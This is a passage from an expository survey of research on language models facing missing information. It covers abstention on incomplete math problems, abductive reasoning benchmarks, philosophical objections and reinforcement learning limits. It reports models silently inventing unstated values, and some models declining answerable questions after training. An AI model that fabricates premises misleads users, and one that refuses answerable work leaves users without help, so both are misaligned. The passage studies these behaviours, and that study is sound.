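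This hardly improved how often Qwen noticed missing information compared with the prompt alone, but Qwen now abstained in over 99% of the cases where it noticed. DeepSeek also became much better at noticing. Noticing and abstaining matched almost perfectly partly because of the format, since a model that must stop after its verdict can't go on to make an assumption. The responses were also far shorter, at about 350 tokens compared with more than 2,600, which leaves fewer places to express a doubt and then ignore it.

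The training lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on complete questions by 5 points, and the trained model declined to answer about 8% of them. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The grading is less of a worry, since people who checked 300 responses for each of the two judgements agreed with the judging model about 96% of the time.

### Rewarding only final answers

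Plain reinforcement learning in that study included incomplete questions, but developers more often train reasoning on problems that all have an answer, and reward only the right one. Tong and colleagues tested how this more common training affects Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. All the versions start from the same fine-tuned model. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and the missing-premise score is the average on the researchers' own five-level scale.

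| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Missing-premise score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.69% | 22.81 |
| Rewarded only for final answers | 93.85% | 8.66 |
| Rewarded for answers or "I don't know" | 88.02% | 48.72 |
| Rewarded for answers, or for asking, conditioning or abstaining | 91.50% | 51.73 |

The missing-premise score isn't a percentage of questions. A score of 8.66 could mean that about a third of the responses stated an assumption and the rest invented a value without saying so. A model that abstained every time would score 50.

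To see how the answer-only reward could have this effect, suppose the starting model responds with a question 5% of the time. Every training problem is complete, so asking gets no reward, while attempting an answer gets a point most of the time. Each adjustment makes the model more likely to answer and less likely to ask, and no training problem has the opposite effect. Exams that give no credit for "I don't know" create the same incentive, but here the reward directly changes the model's parameters. Because the training set has no incomplete problems, nothing in it teaches the model to treat them differently, and when a user supplies one, it looks much like the problems on which answering was usually rewarded.

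The fall from 22.81 to 8.66 has another possible explanation. Tong and colleagues had already fine-tuned the starting model on data they had synthesised, so the answer-only reward may have undone something the model had recently learned rather than a lasting disposition. A larger Qwen model with the same preparation fell from 29.20 to 5.29, while Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such preparation, rose slightly from 3.28 to 6.18. Llama's score had little room to fall, so its result doesn't settle the question, but only the prepared models showed large falls.

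Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Giving the reasoning models more time to think usually improved accuracy but made abstention worse. In another family of models, whose developer had released a copy from each stage of training, the stage that rewarded checkable answers reduced abstention. These models are old, and the model that judged the responses was right only 88% of the time. But Tsvilodub and colleagues compared newer pairs of models from six families in September 2026, and the reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered.

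In the 2025 study, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. In Tong and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had the highest score of the commercial and large open models, at about 20 out of 100, although it was also the judge.

### Training a model to ask

For the version that scored 51.73, Tong and colleagues removed a premise from about 30% of the training problems. On those problems, the model earned 1 point for asking a question, 0.6 for giving a conditional formula and 0.3 for abstaining. It lost 0.3 for making a stated assumption and 1 for inventing information without saying so. Abstention increased quickly during training. Formulas and questions increased more slowly and partly replaced it.

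Compared with answer-only training, this lowered scores by about 2 points on GSM8K and less than 1 point on harder mathematics tests. In shorter training runs, increasing the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 30% and then 50% raised the missing-premise score from 28 to 44 and then 53, but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92% to 90% and then 82%.

Tong and colleagues' model has a small lead over the model that learned only to answer or say "I don't know". They used the same five-level scale to train their model and to grade it, and they caution that the lead shows an improvement by their own standard. Their model also never receives a reply when it asks a question, so the test can't show whether it would use a reply well.

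Qiu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems from which they had deleted a sentence containing a number. If the model reports that information is missing, the training software supplies the deleted sentence and the model then solves the problem. The reward for noticing halves with each turn the model wastes beforehand, and the model is penalized for asking when nothing is missing. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly identified 88% of incomplete problems, up from 28%, and solved 74% of them once it had the missing sentence, up from 21%.

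Qiu and colleagues' model also improved on ordinary GSM8K problems, from 77% to 84% accuracy. They compared it with a model that had no extra training, and half of their training problems were complete, so it also got more practice at ordinary mathematics. Tong and colleagues' model also beat its own starting point on GSM8K, and the drop in accuracy they found was relative to a model that had practised only answering. Asking for missing information is easier in Qiu and colleagues' setting than in real use, because the software always has the missing sentence and real users may not.

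Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised models for continuing to reason after they had noticed the gap. Their reward is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

where *a* is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences of reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then abstains, it earns about 0.63. If it stops at sentence 5, it earns 1. Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters abstained more often after this training, their reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and they lost about 3 points of accuracy on answerable questions.

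A simpler penalty on total length made the reasoning even shorter but lowered accuracy by about 9 points. So it seems important to penalize only the reasoning that comes after the model finds a gap. Models could have avoided the penalty by delaying any mention of the gap, but the researchers found no sign of this.

### Ability or habit

Models that answer when information is missing need better reasoning if they can't tell it is missing, but clearer instructions might be enough if they can tell and answer out of habit. A pilot study in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) supports the second possibility. Mohammadi gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions on subjects such as British visas and university admissions. Some texts covered all three parts and others only one or two. The prompt didn't tell the models to keep to the text.

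Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to point out anything it didn't cover, the figures fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the text did cover.

The study has only 30 cases, all written by one author, and relies on a model as judge. When Mohammadi replaced the judge with a stronger model, the apparent difference in overall accuracy between the two models without the instruction disappeared. The effect of the instruction remained, with unsupported claims at 2% and 9% with it and 85% and 93% without it. The stronger judge also found more cases in which a model answered a covered part of the question but overstated the text, such as by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement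 for all programmes.

These high initial figures aren't error rates, because a claim counted as unsupported even if it was true. Unless a model has been told to keep to the text, it can be reasonable for it to add visa rules that it may well have learned in training. In the pizza problem, by contrast, the model can't have learned how many slices a particular person's pizza has. Mohammadi's result shows that models can keep to a text when told to, but it is weaker evidence that they can spot a missing premise in a problem that looks complete.

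Qiu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on that point because they also tested a prompt that only warns the model that information may be missing. The table shows the percentage of incomplete GSM8K problems that each model identified.

| Model | No warning | Warning in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 45.7 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2 | 79.2 | 84.6 |
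| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 | 88.9 | 96.5 |

For three of the four models, the warning alone achieved more than 80% of the improvement that training did, so those models evidently had most of the ability already. Tong and colleagues found similar evidence in the model rewarded only for final answers. When the prompt offered "I don't know" as a possible reply, the model gave it for 74% of the unanswerable problems in one collection, about the same as before the reinforcement learning. The training had changed the model's default behaviour but left its ability to recognise these problems largely intact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

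Habit doesn't explain everything, though. Even when Gu and colleagues' prompt told the models to check for missing information, Qwen missed 27% of the gaps and DeepSeek missed 43%. On Tong and colleagues' own test, a method that only prompts Qwen3-8B to express its uncertainty scored 9.58, compared with 51.73 for their training, perhaps because the gaps in that test are harder to see. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

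People also sometimes fail to notice missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed answers from 83 volunteers, who recognised complete mathematics questions more reliably than incomplete ones. But the volunteers were better than all the reasoning models at recognising when a question had no definite answer, even though the models' prompt said that information might be missing. The models tended to write more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, while the volunteers spent no longer on them.

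So a warning in the prompt will probably prevent many of the errors when a gap is easy to see, and further training may be necessary when it isn't. Neither would necessarily help if someone fills the gap with a made-up figure. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports how a model answered a problem that left out the price of some goods. When the question added only that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

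Accepting the $3 is defensible, since "given that" can mean "suppose that". But in similar tests that included a reference passage, models sometimes attributed the invented figure to it. A model that is good at detecting missing numbers can still fail to check where a number came from.

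## Tests of inference to the best explanation

In abduction, or inference to the best explanation, the observations never guarantee the answer. A system can decline a mathematics problem that lacks a premise, but it can't decline every time it has to explain something. A doctor or mechanic, for example, still has to act on the most likely cause. Missing data can cause different problems in each of the four steps of abduction: proposing hypotheses, weighing them, seeking more evidence, and revising the conclusion once that evidence arrives.

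### Three possible causes of a rash

Suppose every patient at a clinic has exactly one of three diseases: 60% have A, 30% have B and 10% have C. A new patient has a rash, which occurs in 10% of people with A, 10% of people with B and 90% of people with C. Out of 1,000 patients, 180 have a rash, of whom 60 have A, 30 have B and 90 have C. C is therefore the best explanation, with a probability of 90/180, or 50%.

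There is also a blood test, which is positive for 80% of people with A and 10% of people with B or C, whether or not they have the rash. The table shows how likely each disease is, depending on what the system knows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Rash | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Rash and positive test | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Rash and negative test | 10% | 22.5% | 67.5% |
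| Rash, C never learned | 67% | 33% | – |
| Rash and positive test, C never learned | 94% | 6% | – |
| Rash and negative test, C never learned | 31% | 69% | – |

If C is missing from the training data, the system can't propose it and gives A a probability of 67%. It is then more confident in A than a fully informed system would be in C. If the blood test is negative, the system switches to B, although C is by far the most likely cause. The rash is unusual for both of the diseases the system knows, which is a clue that a disease is missing but not proof, since half of the patients with this rash do have A or B.

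A gap in the data can also distort how the system weighs the hypotheses it knows. If clinics fail to record three quarters of the cases of C, a system that learns from their records will put C at 20% and A at 53%.

Before the blood test, a fully informed system that picks the most likely disease is right half the time. If it orders the test first, it is right about 72% of the time. If a positive result is missing from the operational data, the system concludes C instead of A. It makes the same error if it receives the positive result but keeps its earlier explanation, whose probability has fallen to 15%.

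### The best of a bad lot

In 1989, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation may pick only "the best of a bad lot", which became the usual name for the problem of the missing hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that the inference is reliable only if the best explanation we have thought of would usually also beat the ones we haven't. Van Fraassen saw little reason to believe that people have a special talent for thinking of the right candidates. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, adds that the objection would stand even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, because people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of.

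Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* describes how some philosophers reply that the objection is confused, while others reformulate the inference to avoid it. Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (2024) takes the second approach. In his example, someone finds a mess in the kitchen and is already angry with one of two roommates. He concludes that this roommate made the mess, without ever considering that it might have been the other. Requiring the explanation to be plausible doesn't help, because any roommate sometimes makes a mess. Requiring it to be much better than its rivals doesn't help either, because he has thought of no rivals. A rule that he must first consider seven explanations would also fail, since the right one might be the eighth.

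Davey's solution requires the explanation to be the best of all those *easily available*. These include explanations the person would think of after calm reflection, and those in a textbook at hand or known to a physicist standing nearby. General relativity, for example, was not easily available to the ancient Greeks. For harder cases, Davey also requires justified beliefs about the set of available explanations as a whole. People usually have such beliefs only late in an inquiry, when they already know the subject well.

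By this standard, a system that can search a medical textbook isn't justified in diagnosing A until it has looked for diseases like C. That is sensible advice, and a search tool makes many more explanations easily available. But Davey's rule is about when a conclusion is justified, and he doesn't claim that the best available explanation is usually true. If no textbook describes C, the system can search diligently and still misdiagnose.

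*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reject every explanation they are offered. Each of its 216 problems offered a hypothesis, its opposite, and "Neither is a good explanation", which was correct half the time. On the problems where "neither" was correct, GPT-4 never chose it without worked examples. With eight worked examples, GPT-4 chose it 3% of the time and Llama 3 70B chose it 63% of the time.

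The models tested are old, and the test is a poor imitation of a bad lot. In every problem where "neither" was correct, one of the other options followed deductively from what the problem stated. For example, if everything white was in the bag and these balls are white, then the balls were in the bag, although this doesn't explain why they are white. A model that picks this option has treated an implication as an explanation, but the option is still true. Newer models recognised many unanswerable mathematics problems when a prompt warned them, though a missing number is probably easier to notice than a missing hypothesis.

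### Learning explanations from incomplete records

In the rash example, the system already had the probabilities, but in practice it would have to learn them from records with gaps. Juba, Li and Miller proved in *Learning Abduction under Partial Observability* (2017) that an algorithm can find good explanations in such records under certain conditions. Each record describes one case, such as a car, and marks each attribute as true, false or unobserved. An explanation for "the engine does not run" is a list of alternatives, such as "the tank is empty, or the key is not turned". Each alternative can combine up to *k* attributes.

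If *c* is the thing to explain, a good explanation must meet two conditions:

- Plausibility: P(the record proves at least one alternative) ≥ μ
- Weak entailment: P(the record proves that *c* is false | the record proves at least one alternative) ≤ ε

The first condition rules out "a comet hit the car", which would stop the engine but almost never happens. The second rules out anything that often occurs in cars whose engines are known to run.

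A system can sometimes use background knowledge to derive a fact that a record leaves out. For example, one car's record might list the tank as empty. Another might list only a fuel gauge reading of zero, and the system can then derive that the tank is empty from a background rule about gauges. A third might list neither, in which case the system can't derive that the tank is empty, even though it is.

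The algorithm lists every combination of up to *k* attributes and deletes those that appear too often in records of running engines. It then keeps adding the combination that covers the most new records, until it has covered a share μ of the records. If a good explanation with *r* alternatives and an error rate of ε exists, then with high probability the algorithm finds one whose error rate is at most roughly *r*(log log *n* + log *k*)ε, where *n* is the number of attributes. This bound omits constants and terms that depend on the desired precision and confidence. The best earlier guarantee multiplied ε by the square root of *n* to the power *k*. With 1,000 attributes, *k* = 2 and *r* = 3, the multiplier is about 8 instead of 1,000.

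The guarantee applies to the error rate that can be proved from the records, which may differ greatly from the true rate. Suppose 1,000 cars have a worn belt and the engine runs in 500 of them, but mechanics note a running engine in only 5 of those 500. The measured error rate of "the belt is worn" is then 0.5%, but the true rate is 50%. Juba and colleagues chose this lenient condition to avoid rejecting a good explanation merely because the outcome is often impossible to check. They treat the results as possible causes that may guide further investigation.

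Gaps in the records can also hide a correct explanation. If 4% of cars have an empty tank but the records show this for only 0.4%, a plausibility threshold of 1% will exclude an empty tank as an explanation. And if the records have no attribute for the fuel filter, the algorithm can never generate a blocked filter as an explanation, however many cars the records cover.

### Choosing an explanation and producing one

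*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested eight language models on 27 existing datasets, which include medical cases, detective stories, cloud-computing failures and cyberattacks. The model gets all the evidence at once in 21 datasets, receives it in a fixed sequence in one, and has to ask for it in five. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and six open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the strongest systems can do. With only 50 cases per dataset, a single score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

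Two of the datasets, ART and e-CARE, have one version in which models choose between given explanations and another in which they write their own. ART questions are about what happened between two moments in a story, and e-CARE questions are about everyday causes. On ART, models scored an average of 84.5% when choosing and 38.2% when writing. On e-CARE, they averaged 82.8% and 47.5%.

Guessing accounts for some of the difference. With two options, a model that could solve 69% of the ART questions and guessed the rest would score 84.5%. The scoring may account for much more. In one ART story, a man's wife has a public holiday and the couple then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The correct option is that they spent the day cycling at a lake. A model's answer that "they went hiking" is an equally good explanation, but the judging model may mark it wrong because it doesn't match the cycling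 trip. In tests for Salimi and colleagues' earlier survey, *Wiring the 'Why'*, GPT-5.4's explanations won 71% of comparisons with human-written ones on ART.

Medical diagnosis provides better evidence, because the answer is a particular disease. On DDXPlus, a collection of patient cases, the same survey found that the best model had the right disease among its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked diagnoses from a list. Without a list to choose from, the best score was 63%. A list that contains the right answer removes the bad-lot problem, so multiple-choice scores probably overestimate how well a model would do in a clinic.

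High scores on short multiple-choice questions may not require much reasoning. *AbductionBench* also tested Jev, a commercial decision system that isn't a language model and returns only a choice. It scored 88% on e-CARE, and only two of the 16 combinations of model and prompt did better. On long detective stories it scored 36%, compared with 73% for the best language model.

### Evidence that arrives later

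In the dataset with sequential evidence, a model must name the group behind a cyberattack. It sees 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a group after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. About 326 of the first answers were wrong, and the models corrected only seven of them, or about 2%, by the final turn. In two other runs, the first answer was right and the final one was wrong.

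Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. That is reasonable, but a model that knows almost nothing about the group responsible would also stay wrong, because more evidence can't lead it to a name it never learned. Giving the models all the evidence at once would help distinguish anchoring from a lack of knowledge, but the benchmark has no such version of these cases. The smallest model changed its answer in 48% of runs and never reached the right one, which fits a lack of knowledge better.

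In all the tests with several turns, the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, which doesn't allow users to switch it off. A model that reasons at length before each answer might revise more often. The researchers also ran each case only once.

When models had to request evidence, another model judged whether each question or test was relevant to the right answer. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of relevant questions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured. For GPT-5.6 Luna it fell from 37% to 18%, and the other six models also declined. Part of the decline is a selection effect, because easy cases finish early and leave the hard ones for later steps. It is also natural to ask the most useful question first. The judge had access to the right answer, so it may have marked some questions irrelevant that were sensible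 when asked.

Only 35% of these runs began with a relevant question. Those runs reached the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the others. A good first question may lead to a better diagnosis, but a model that already suspects the right disease will also ask better questions. The best results were only 58% on one set of simulated medical examinations and 10% on finding the cause of cloud-computing failures.

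### Longer reasoning

The researchers also compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning, using the datasets that supply all the evidence at once. Reasoning helped most when the model had to derive an explanation from a chain of facts. On one set of logic puzzles, it raised the score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 13% to 68%. On open-ended tasks, reasoning often lowered scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 77% to 65% when it had to propose mechanisms in materials science.

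Beyond a few steps, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 79% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53% when it wrote eight. Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% at six steps to 48% at twelve. This doesn't show that cutting the reasoning short would help, because hard cases lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. The pattern also held among inputs of similar length, but those can still differ in difficulty.

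Wrong answers more often contained an unresolved contradiction near the start of the reasoning than correct ones did. In one detective story, GPT-5.6 Luna named Rusty as the thief because the thief had left a note in a chapter that mattered to Rusty, and it interpreted the later clues to fit. In another attempt at the same story, it identified Uncle Ezra as the only person who controlled the stolen book's hiding place, and it got the answer right. The model had the same evidence both times, so a gap in the data can't explain the error.

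### Abduction compared with deduction and induction

In a survey, Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three earlier studies of language models. Median accuracy was 80% on deduction, 42.5% on abduction and 29% on induction. Most combinations of model and method scored below 50% on abduction, including many that did well on deduction. They advise caution because few experiments have tested the same model on all three kinds of reasoning under similar conditions, and each median combines results from different models, prompts and datasets.

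Some of the difference between models' scores on deduction and abduction may again come from how answers are scored. A deductive problem usually has one right answer, while several hypotheses may explain the same observation. In one task from the survey, the model must supply a missing fact that would make a conclusion follow. The best model gave the exact expected answer 21.5% of the time, but scored 62 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit. The figures are therefore fairly weak evidence that models are worse at abduction itself.

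### Erik Larson's argument

The computer scientist Erik Larson argues that machine learning can't do abduction, according to TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, an article about his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He says deduction, induction and abduction are formally distinct, so neither deduction nor induction, nor any combination of the two, can turn into abduction. He classes machine learning as induction, which means that "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak". Yet understanding language, or working out why a street is wet on a sunny day, requires guessing which of endlessly many hypotheses are worth considering. Larson therefore expects larger models and more data to fail without a new theory of abduction.

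Larson also calls earlier attempts to automate abduction, including networks that calculate the probabilities of causes, "abduction in name only". The same criticism would apply to the rash example, because it shows how to weigh A, B and C but not how anyone came to think of them.

Larson's argument wrongly assumes that a system's training method limits the kinds of inference it can make. He regards deduction and abduction as equally distinct from induction, so his reasoning also implies that machine learning could never produce a system that does deduction. Yet the median score on deductive tasks was 80%. If the training method determined the result, these systems should have done best on induction, but their scores were lowest there.

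The tests also count against the claim that machine learning can't handle tasks that need abduction. Without a list of diseases to choose from, models named the right one among their top three in 63% of cases, and they often wrote better explanations than people did. Training can also improve these skills. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reward was the average of three parts: whether the answer was right, what share of the observations the reasoning addressed, and whether the reasoning ran from the evidence to the explanation.

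In one ART story, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling. The explanation from a model rewarded only for right answers was that he had seen a shooting star reflected in the water and wished on it. The explanation from the model trained with the three-part reward was that he had thrown in a penny and made a wish. On 11 tasks outside the training data, the three-part reward raised scores by an average of 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over models rewarded only for right answers. Scores also rose on the four tasks that didn't involve abduction, so part of the gain is probably in general reasoning.

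A weaker version of Larson's view fits the evidence better. He describes abduction as people quickly discarding wrong hypotheses and looking for new ones, and the models in *AbductionBench* rarely did this when evidence arrived in stages. But those models were mostly small and ran with little or no built-in reasoning, so the result may not hold for stronger systems.

The claim that inferences must already be in the data is harder to judge. The models that identified an unnamed city as Paris from its distances to other cities reached a conclusion that no training document stated, though they already had information about Paris. Human discoveries often work in a similar way. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was departing from its predicted orbit, and two astronomers independently proposed an undiscovered eighth planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Their explanation applied the familiar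 idea of a planet to a new case. If this counts as abduction, then it should also count when a model combines familiar ideas to explain a new observation.

Larson may instead mean hypotheses that need an entirely new concept, and the tests described here can't show whether models can produce those. *AbductionBench* includes several datasets on scientific discovery, but it compares each answer with an existing reference explanation, so a correct hypothesis that nobody had thought of before would probably count as wrong.

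## Reinforcement learning on models with missing skills

In the last two sections, reinforcement learning made models better at noticing missing information and at explaining observations, but those models could already do both some of the time. If a model's training data left out a skill entirely, the model may never succeed at a task that needs it, so reinforcement learning has little successful behavior to reinforce.

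### Why the training needs an occasional success

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem and earns 1 point for each correct one and 0 for each wrong one. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged if every solution to a problem is wrong. GRPO, a more common method, has the same result because it compares each solution's score with the average for that problem, and if all the scores are 0, every score equals the average.

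If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 64 attempts, that is 47% when *p* is 1 in 100, 6% when it is 1 in 1,000, and 0.06% when it is 1 in 100,000. A developer who lets the model try each of 2,000 problems 64 times, for a total of 128,000 attempts, can expect about 1.3 successes when *p* is 1 in 100,000 and will get none when *p* is zero.

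The developer may be unable to tell these two cases apart. A model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt has a 28% chance of failing all 128,000 attempts, so failing every attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

### Solution coverage

A model's solution coverage is the probability it assigns to complete, correct solutions before further training. Researchers often estimate it with pass@*k*, the share of problems the model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

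Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a more exact measure. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a reference source of good solutions gives to solution *y* of problem *x*, and let π̂(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov*N*(π ‖ π̂) = P[π(*y* | *x*) / π̂(*y* | *x*) ≥ *N*]

where *x* is a random problem and *y* is a random solution from the reference source. It is the probability that the model rates a good solution at least *N* times less likely than the reference does, so a low value means good coverage.

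Suppose there are ten equally common problems, each with a single reference solution. The model gives that solution a probability of 1/2 for six of the problems, 1/100 for three, and 1/100,000 for one. Cov64 is then 40%, because four of the solutions have a probability of 1/64 or less, and Cov200 is 10%, because only one has a probability of 1/200 or less.

Chen and colleagues prove that this measure determines how well best-of-*N* sampling can work, where the model writes many solutions and a checker picks the best one. If Cov*N* is at most one half and the model writes at least 2*N* ln(1/ε) solutions, its success rate falls short of the reference's by at most Cov*N* + ε. In the example, with *N* = 200 and ε = 1%, about 1,840 solutions per problem guarantee a shortfall of no more than 11 percentage points. Good coverage is also necessary, because for any number of attempts *k* there is some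 task on which the shortfall is at least half of Cov2*k*.

These proofs don't extend to reinforcement learning, which changes the model as training proceeds. For methods such as GRPO, Chen and colleagues say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

Their main theorem shows that learning to predict text tends to produce good coverage of that text, and that coverage can improve faster than average prediction error as the data grow. But the theorem helps with a later task only if the text contains good solutions to it reasonably often. If a typical response in the text is correct one time in ten, the guarantee for the task is ten times weaker than the guarantee for the text, and at one time in 10,000 it is 10,000 times weaker and usually useless.

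Missing mass, the chance of meeting something that a sample doesn't contain, also matters here. Suppose one response in 10,000 uses a particular technique. A training set of 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If it contains none, a model that matches the frequencies in its data will give the technique a probability of zero. This hardly affects coverage averaged over all the text, but it leaves the model with no coverage on a developer's task that needs the technique.

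Average prediction error can hide this kind of loss. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to find routes through networks of points. One rule for choosing between routes applied to 90% of the problems, and the opposite rule applied to the other 10%. Late in training, the average error kept falling, but coverage got worse because the model was losing the rarer rule.

### How much exposure is enough

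In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems, so they controlled everything the models learned. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations in its solution, and they could put the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which mostly rules out lucky guesses.

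In one experiment, the pretraining data covered problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in a second, unfamiliar setting. The researchers varied how much of the data came from the second setting. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems of all difficulties, half from each setting.

When the unfamiliar setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve problems in it, even with practice on them. At 1%, they learned to solve problems with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The models had already learned the arithmetic in the familiar setting, so they seem to have needed only enough simple examples to connect that arithmetic to the new setting.

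The 1% threshold is unlikely to hold generally. If the shares were measured in tokens, 0.1% of the data was about 10 million tokens and 1% was about 100 million. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the amount. In a web collection of 15 trillion tokens, 1% would be 150 billion tokens, far more than exist for most specialised subjects.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model only on problems of up to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it sometimes solved problems of 11 to 14 operations but almost never those of 15 to 20. They then tried reinforcement learning on problems from four ranges of difficulty. On problems of up to 10 operations, the training made a correct first attempt more likely but never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128,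 both on new problems in that range and on the harder ones, by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that practice problems need to be just beyond what the model can do reliably; problems that are much too hard produce too few rewards.

Practice on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones. Suppose a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves a four-step problem about once in 123 attempts, so with 64 attempts per problem it will solve about 40% of such problems at least once. It solves a ten-step problem about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. If practice on four-step problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve 60% of ten-step problems on the first attempt, although it may never have solved one in training.

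### Known skills that a model has never combined

A model may have every skill a task requires and still never produce a complete solution. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds three to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. For example, F followed by G turns 12345 into 53451.

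Qu trained three small models in different ways before reinforcement learning. Some learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Some of each kind then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined F and G. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning. The figures from after reinforcement learning are averages of three runs.

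| Taught beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

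Models that had learned only F never improved. Models that had learned both operations could perform each one almost perfectly on its own, but two of the three still gained nothing from reinforcement learning on the combinations. Knowing G as well as F did reduce the number of combined examples a model needed for reinforcement learning to work, from 300 to 100.

Gemma, the exception, failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems before reinforcement learning but succeeded almost half the time afterwards. Qu looked back at the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 21,000 attempts, and at that rate the smaller test had about a 64% chance of showing no successes. The test had therefore missed a low but useful level of coverage.

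Tests of separate skills can also mislead. After 300 combined examples, the models that had never learned G by itself used it correctly within some complete solutions, but scored about zero when tested on G alone. A developer who tested only the separate operations would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't use G. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that measuring separate skills is better than measuring how often a model produces complete solutions.

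*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of mathematical sub-problems. After a model had seen worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems with three to five parts. Without these examples, the same training produced no improvement, although the model could already solve each part separately.

### Missing habits of reasoning

Two models can start with similar scores and respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two older 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved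 about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

The researchers suspected that Llama lacked useful habits, so they counted how often each model checked its results, abandoned an approach that wasn't working, set intermediate goals, and worked backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen did all four much more often than Llama.

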